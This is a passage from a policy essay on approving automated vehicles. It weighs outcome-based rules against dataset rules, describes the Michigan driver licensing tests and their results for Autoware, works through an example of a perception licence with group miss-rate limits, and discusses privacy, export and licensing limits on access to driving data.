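| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, with the full system due in 2027 | Depends on detailed rules | No dataset rule in the Act | The government |
| ISO 21448 | No | Yes | In guidance only | Whoever the company chooses |
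| UL 4600 | No | Yes | Yes | An independent assessor |
| ISO/TS 5083 | No | Yes | Less than ISO/PAS 8800 | Whoever the company chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Yes | Yes | Whoever the company chooses |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Provides measures | Yes | Whoever the company chooses |

### Should the rules judge the vehicle or its data?

Many regulators and manufacturers prefer rules about outcomes. The mandate for the next phase of the UN work calls for performance-based, technology-neutral requirements. One reason is that the technology changes faster than regulations. A rule written in 2019 might have required a certain number of accurately labelled boxes around pedestrians. An end-to-end system can learn much of its driving from recordings without such boxes, so the rule would have burdened its developer without necessarily making the vehicle safer.

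Developers could also easily meet a fixed data requirement with unsuitable data, such as 10,000 images of an empty motorway. If an authority published a standard test set, developers would tune their systems to it.

These are good reasons not to write a required number of images into law. But an approval authority cannot judge a new vehicle by its outcomes, because the vehicle has none yet. The authority has only test results, so a performance requirement is only as reliable as the test data. If the test set leaves out the pedestrians who are hardest to see, a vehicle that misses them can still meet a rule that demands low miss rates.

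Outcomes on the road also take too long to reveal failures that affect rare groups. A fleet might need years to encounter enough wheelchair users at night to show that it often fails to detect them, and its overall crash record would hardly change in the meantime. Under explicit rules, an authority could ask before approval how many such encounters the test included.

The Dutch proposal for a management system would check how a company works instead of using fixed tests or fixed datasets. Process checks are useful for finding missing steps, such as comparing test data with training data, but they are weaker evidence that the steps worked. Kang and colleagues found errors in most of the Lyft scenes they examined, although a leading vendor had vetted the labels. An auditor who read only the vendor's procedures would probably have missed those errors.

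The most explicit alternative presented to UN regulators is *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering department, proposed in September 2025. WMG's OASISS method, described earlier, compares a dataset with the place where the vehicle will be used. The method is meant to work for any kind of driving system, which answers part of the objection about changing technology, because vehicles will encounter rain and wheelchair users whatever neural network they use.

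Explicit rules are easiest to justify for test data. An authority could require every manufacturer to report how it chose its test recordings, how many separate encounters they contain in each important condition, and what an independent audit found about the labels. This requirement would not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Compliance would take time and money, which would be especially hard on small companies, but manufacturers need to do much of this work anyway to make an honest safety case.

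Detailed rules for training data are harder to justify. A developer who trains on strange or unbalanced recordings may still produce an excellent detector, and a good test would show it. But the authority needs some information about the training data, because it can't judge whether a test was independent without knowing where and when those data were recorded. The manufacturer could give the authority a list of places and dates, and the sources of any pretrained networks, without publishing its recordings. It could also let an inspector search for duplicates on the manufacturer's computers.

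## A licensing test for automated vehicles, and the data behind it

Under current approval rules, manufacturers choose most of the evidence used to assess their own vehicles. A licensing test would let an authority choose that evidence instead, as one does for human drivers.

The first driving licences did not certify skill. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (McLachlan, 2022) describes Karl Benz's permit of 1888 as mainly permission for his motor car to use the roads of Mannheim. Britain introduced drivers' licences in 1903 but had no practical test until 1935. An automated vehicle again combines permission for the car with permission for the driver, because the car is also the driver, as Saripalli (2018) points out in *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*. In the US, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles while the states license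 drivers, so it isn't obvious who should run a driving test for automated vehicles.

### From an eye test to a national driving test

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, argued that people have to pass a test because their eyesight, knowledge and skill vary. Automated vehicles vary too, since each manufacturer has its own sensors, maps and software. Examiners check a person's eyesight but not whether she can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, because nearly everyone can. Sivak and Schoettle thought that a computer should have to demonstrate this ability. They cited CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Programs can now solve many CAPTCHAs, but their ability to recognise unusual road hazards is still worth testing.

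CIO's *Will self-driving cars have to pass road tests?* describes a proposal to test each new model, not every car. The proposal considers graduated licences, under which young people practise in easy conditions before they may drive alone at night, but rejects them for cars in general on the grounds that a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't. That is too simple for a learned system, which may work at night but less reliably than by day. The proposal instead suggests a restricted licence, under which a manufacturer could get permission for everything except night and snow, then apply for a full licence after improving the vehicle. This is close to licensing a vehicle for its ODD.

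One problem they left open is that careful human drivers often break minor rules, for example by speeding to merge with fast traffic. An examiner would have to decide whether a car passes by obeying the law or by driving as others do.

A car's sensors can also deteriorate after it has passed a licensing test. *Vision test for autonomous cars* (Klose, 2021) describes how a team at the Swiss research institute Empa drove a Lexus with a camera, lidar and radar around a 180-metre track to learn when such sensors make mistakes or fail. Professional drivers must repeat their eye tests, and the team wanted an equivalent for cars that are several years old. The Swiss roads office helped pay for the work because it wants to assess automated systems regularly and independently of manufacturers. Such a test can detect a worn-out lidar, but not errors in how a network interprets good lidar data.

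Henry Liu runs Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles at the University of Michigan. Mcity (2021) demonstrated an early version of an independent test. A shuttle planned for Detroit began a later, two-part version in 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). In October 2024, Liu called for a national test that automated vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* lists some of the skills he would test: turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and detecting and yielding to a small pedestrian.

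### The Michigan tests

In 2025 Liu and colleagues at Michigan published both parts, the Driver Licensing Test and the Driving Intelligence Test. They tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software, for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather.

The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios, which together represent 71.5% of crashes in such driving. The testers divide each scenario into cases. For a cut-in, a case is a combination of the other car's distance and relative speed when it starts to change lanes. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 real cut-ins from Argoverse 2 and calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each case. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of the human drivers used. The testers leave out trivial cases and those in which no recorded driver braked hard enough to avoid a crash, and choose more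 cases from the riskiest part of the range.

They run each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and a single failed case fails the whole test. The table shows how Autoware did in simulation.

| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 7 |
| Oncoming car drifts out of its lane | 51 | 51 |
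| Another car turns left across the path | 57 | 21 |
| Tested car turns left | 53 | 0 |
| Another car turns right into the path | 72 | 39 |
| Tested car turns right | 37 | 11 |
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Tested car enters a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the road | 84 | 0 |
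| Traffic signal | 40 | 0 |

Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases but only 6 of the 14 scenarios, so it failed the test. (The paper's introduction gives eight scenarios, but its results have six.) The other road users follow a fixed course and don't react to the tested car, so real drivers might have prevented some of the collisions.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated Mcity in random traffic. Importance sampling speeds up the test, as in the earlier Michigan experiments. The test has no pass mark, but after about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

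The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This is weak evidence of realism, because the researchers had set the simulated drivers' rate of inattention to match Michigan's crash statistics. They also excluded laps on which Autoware got stuck. But the test found faults that nobody had listed in advance. In one roundabout, Autoware stopped permanently if another car encroached by a particular small amount, and its developers fixed the fault after receiving the report.

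None of these results measure Autoware's perception, because the testers gave the software the exact positions of all other road users. They did the same when they ran the Driving Intelligence Test with a real Lincoln on the track. Only a Tesla Model 3 with an older version of Full Self-Driving had to use its own sensors. It passed all ten of its cases, five with a dummy car turning across its path and five with a child dummy crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if the five child cases were independent, passing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in such cases is below about 45%.

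Liu and colleagues left out perception partly on purpose. They want to measure how a vehicle behaves when its components work properly, and they suggest adding simulated sensor data later. An authority that adopted the two tests unchanged would still need to test perception separately.

### Whether a car can take a driver's test

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is the primary author of the safety standard UL 4600, according to his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). In *A Driver Test for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), he argued that a driving test is only half of what a person needs for a licence, and the other half is being 16. A 12-year-old who drives perfectly can't get a licence, because society uses age as a rough measure of judgement, such as recognising that something is wrong and slowing down. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*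 (2020), he adds that ordinary tests don't include a burst tyre or failed brakes, and examiners assume a reasonably mature person will cope with these.

The Michigan results illustrate why that assumption fails for software. Autoware avoided people at a crosswalk in all 50 cases but hit them in 26 of 33 cases away from one. In one of those cases, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away, a distance the researchers rated low-risk, and the car braked late and weakly. An examiner who watched a human driver stop smoothly at several crosswalks could reasonably expect her to stop for someone crossing further down the street.

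Perception can fail in equally unfamiliar ways. A person who switches from an SUV to a subcompact doesn't need a new eye test, but Embacher and colleagues found that a detector can lose much of its accuracy when its cameras make the same move.

Driving tests are also poor at predicting which people will crash. In 1982 an Australian parliamentary committee, quoted by McLachlan, concluded that no existing test could exclude the drivers most likely to have accidents without also excluding very large numbers who would have none.

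A licensing test can be useful without being sufficient. Liu acknowledges that no test could prevent all crashes, but says a test would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road. The Driver Licensing Test would have kept Autoware off the road. Koopman agrees that a car unable to pass a driver's test has a problem, but he objects to treating a pass as proof of safety. He wants evidence of rigorous engineering to replace "being 16", the minimum age for a human driver.

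Random traffic can also stop a developer from preparing for known cases, which Liu and colleagues give as an advantage of their second test. This works only for variations the program can generate. If the simulated town has no wheelchair users, the vehicle won't encounter one however many random laps it drives.

State officials have a different objection. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' (AAMVA) *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (March 2024) advises states not to impose a skills test for now, because each state might set a different one and would have to employ experts. An earlier edition, *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems Guidelines* (2022), also warned that state certification could create a "false sense of security" and make the state liable, but it didn't rule out a federal or third-party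 scheme. In its February 2026 comments on the draft UN rules, AAMVA asked the US government to require independent review of safety cases. The administrators therefore seem mainly concerned with who does the checking.

Some in the industry oppose more federal rules. Transport Topics notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long complained that federal regulation impedes innovation. Liu replies that a company confident enough to deploy thousands of vehicles should find a basic test easy, and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities. He says in Michigan Engineering's *Mcity opens for remote testing of autonomous vehicle technologies* (2024) that the lack of a federal framework is delaying the technology. His argument is persuasive for a short test of basic skills, but a test that could measure low failure rates would cost far more.

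### A worked perception licence

Suppose an authority wants to license a robotaxi's perception system for city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, but not in snow.

**Exposure.** The authority first randomly samples driving in the planned area and publishes, for each ODD, how often a car encounters each kind of road user in each condition. Applicants then can't choose a mix of road users and conditions that favours their system.

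**Minimum encounters and limits.** The authority requires 1,000 independent encounters in each group. A miss means failing to detect the person in time to stop. To pass, the vehicle must show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of encounters in every group, which allows at most four misses in 1,000. Its average miss rate, weighted by exposure, must also be below 0.5%. These limits are examples, and a real authority would have to justify its own.

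| Group | Share of encounters | Misses in 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 68% | 1 | Pass |
| Adults at night | 25% | 4 | Pass |
| Children by day | 5% | 3 | Pass |
| Children at night | 1.5% | 15 | Fail |
| Wheelchair users | 0.5% | 20 | Fail |

The weighted average is 0.22%, and even the upper end of its 95% range is below 0.5%. Without a limit for each group, this system would get a licence even though it misses wheelchair users about 20 times as often as adults by day.

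The developer could respond to the result for children by giving up night driving and applying for a restricted licence. She can't do the same for wheelchair users, because a robotaxi can't control who is on the street, so she has to improve the system.

Group limits make the test harder for good systems too. A system with a true miss rate of 0.3% in every group has an 82% chance of passing any one group but a 36% chance of passing all five. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 98% chance of passing all five. An authority could reduce unlucky failures by using more encounters per group.

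At one encounter every 50 hours, five test cars driving 10 hours a day would need nearly three years to encounter 1,000 wheelchair users in ordinary traffic. The authority could instead pay wheelchair users to travel along ordinary streets on the test route. The cars would then encounter them more often than in ordinary traffic, but the authority could correct for this by weighting the results with the published exposure figures.

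**Different sensor layouts.** The simplest test would replay the same secret recordings to every applicant's system. But the recordings come from one set of sensors, and a system designed for other camera positions might fail because of the mismatch. The authority has several alternatives:

| Method | Same scenes for every vehicle? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the recordings for each layout | Yes | The redrawn images may be easier or harder than real ones |
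| Stage encounters on a track | Yes | Few cases, and dummies in place of people |
| Have each vehicle drive routes chosen by the authority | No | Some vehicles will get harder encounters |
| Require standard sensors | Yes | Manufacturers couldn't improve their sensors |

Driving real routes seems the best main test, because each vehicle uses its own sensors to detect real people. The authority would choose the routes and times at short notice, and weight the results by condition to correct for some of the differences in difficulty. It would also need reference labels from a source other than the system under test, such as a drone or extra roof sensors.

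The vehicle would have to save its detections in a standard format. This could be a problem for end-to-end systems, which may not produce a list of pedestrians. The authority could judge such a system by whether it slows down for people, but that would test perception and planning together.

**Cost.** The most thorough KITTI audit took four minutes per box. At that rate, labelling each of the 5,000 people once would take about 330 hours. Annotators would also have to search the recordings for people, and the authority would have to pay for the driving. The total cost would be modest for a large robotaxi company but could be a serious obstacle for a small one. Authorities could share the cost by accepting each other's results where the ODDs match.

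Developers will concentrate on whatever the test measures. This is useful if they get better at detecting all wheelchair users, but not if they only learn to detect the ones in the test set. If the authority keeps a stored test set, it should therefore replace part of it every year and report only a pass or fail for each group. Applicants who fail also need to examine their failures, to correct them and to appeal, so the authority could release those encounters and never use them again.

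It should also limit retakes. A system that misses exactly 1% of one group has about a 3% chance of passing that part of the test by luck. If the developer could take 20 fresh tests without improving the system, the chance of passing that part at least once would be about 45%.

Developers update their software too often to repeat the road test each time. The recordings from the first test match the vehicle's sensor layout, so the authority can use them to compare each new version with the last. It would need to withhold the recordings from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. A new camera position would require new drives, and occasional road tests would still be necessary as traffic changes. For older cars, the authority could add a regular sensor check like Empa's.

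### Who can check the data

Such a licence would give the public a pass or fail, but outsiders would need more information to judge whether the test was good. The best-known template for documenting a dataset is the "datasheet" that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and maintenance. A datasheet for a driving test should also include figures on encounters, scene selection and label errors, along with the distance between test and training locations.

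Companies could publish most of these figures without revealing recordings. They have better reasons to keep the images confidential, since a collection of rare failures is expensive to build and could help a competitor.

An auditor who examines confidential data on a company's premises should draw the random sample herself, because a company that chooses the frames could leave out the worst ones. Who pays her also matters, because a company can stop hiring auditors who find too many faults. AAMVA would combine independent review of safety cases with public summaries that protect business secrets. It also wants companies to publish near-misses, traffic violations and the nature of software updates, and it wants an international database of safety incidents, which could help authorities spot a fault that appears in several countries.

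Scenario libraries hold descriptions of dangerous situations, which developers can share more easily than recordings. An entry might describe a van 20 metres ahead and a child who steps out from behind it at 5 km/h. This reveals nobody's identity and works with any sensor layout, because each developer can create the scene in a simulator or on a track. WMG helped to found one, Safety Pool. But if an entry describes only movements, it leaves out the low sun, dark coat or dirty lens that might make the child hard to detect. Libraries are therefore more useful for testing planning than perception, unless their entries include these details.

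Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), video in which people are identifiable is personal data. Whoever records it needs a legal basis for keeping and sharing it. A test set with many children and wheelchair users is particularly sensitive because it may reveal information about health, which the GDPR protects more strongly.

Many publishers blur faces and number plates to protect people's privacy before releasing recordings. If the training and test images have the same blur, a detector could learn to find the blur instead of the person, a clue it would not have on the road. An authority could avoid this by testing on unblurred images in a secure facility.

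**Export limits.** Some recordings can't easily leave the country where they were made. China's 2021 rules on automotive data cover video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The GDPR requires safeguards for transfers to countries whose privacy protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate. Since April 2025, US rules have restricted transfers of large collections of precise location data to China and several other countries.

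A European authority might therefore be unable to obtain the Chinese recordings a carmaker used to train its system, even if the carmaker wanted to cooperate. The authority could send its duplicate-checking program to China and receive only the results, but it would have to trust whoever ran the program there. This matters most when one country recognises another's approval.

**Data licences.** Public datasets avoid some of these obstacles, but their owners restrict who may use them and for what purposes. The Waymo Open licence permits non-commercial research, including benchmarking for publication, but excludes purposes "intended for or directed towards litigation, licensing, or enforcement, even in part". "Licensing" may refer to patents and other intellectual property rather than permission to drive, but an authority would need legal advice before using the data to license vehicles. Waymo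 warns that the terms aren't an open-source licence and invites people who need different terms to contact the company.

Motional, the robotaxi developer that released nuScenes, also offers nuPlan, a planning dataset with 1,200 hours of driving from four cities. Motional (2021) calls it "essentially a virtual driving test". It is "free of charge for academic use, and licensing is available for commercial purposes". A rival robotaxi company would therefore have to negotiate a license with Motional to use the test commercially.

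Torc, the company behind TruckDrive, tells users who are unsure whether their use is commercial not to "proceed without first contacting us." Under its *Commercial Use Policy*, unlicensed commercial use is "a material breach of the License", even if the user only later learns that the use was commercial. Torc promises to answer questions promptly, but a small testing company may still decide not to risk using the data.

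These terms favour university researchers, who can test published detectors and report the results. They may exclude a laboratory that charges for its work, an expert witness for an injured pedestrian, or an engineer working for a regulator. NVIDIA's licence forbids using its data to help public authorities enforce rules. The people with the clearest right to use public driving data therefore often lack access to the software in commercial vehicles. Manufacturers have access to their own software, but they have an interest in the result.

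An authority can avoid depending on these licences by recording its own test data or paying for the right to use someone else's. To check whether a manufacturer trained on the same streets, it also needs a legal right to inspect the training records.
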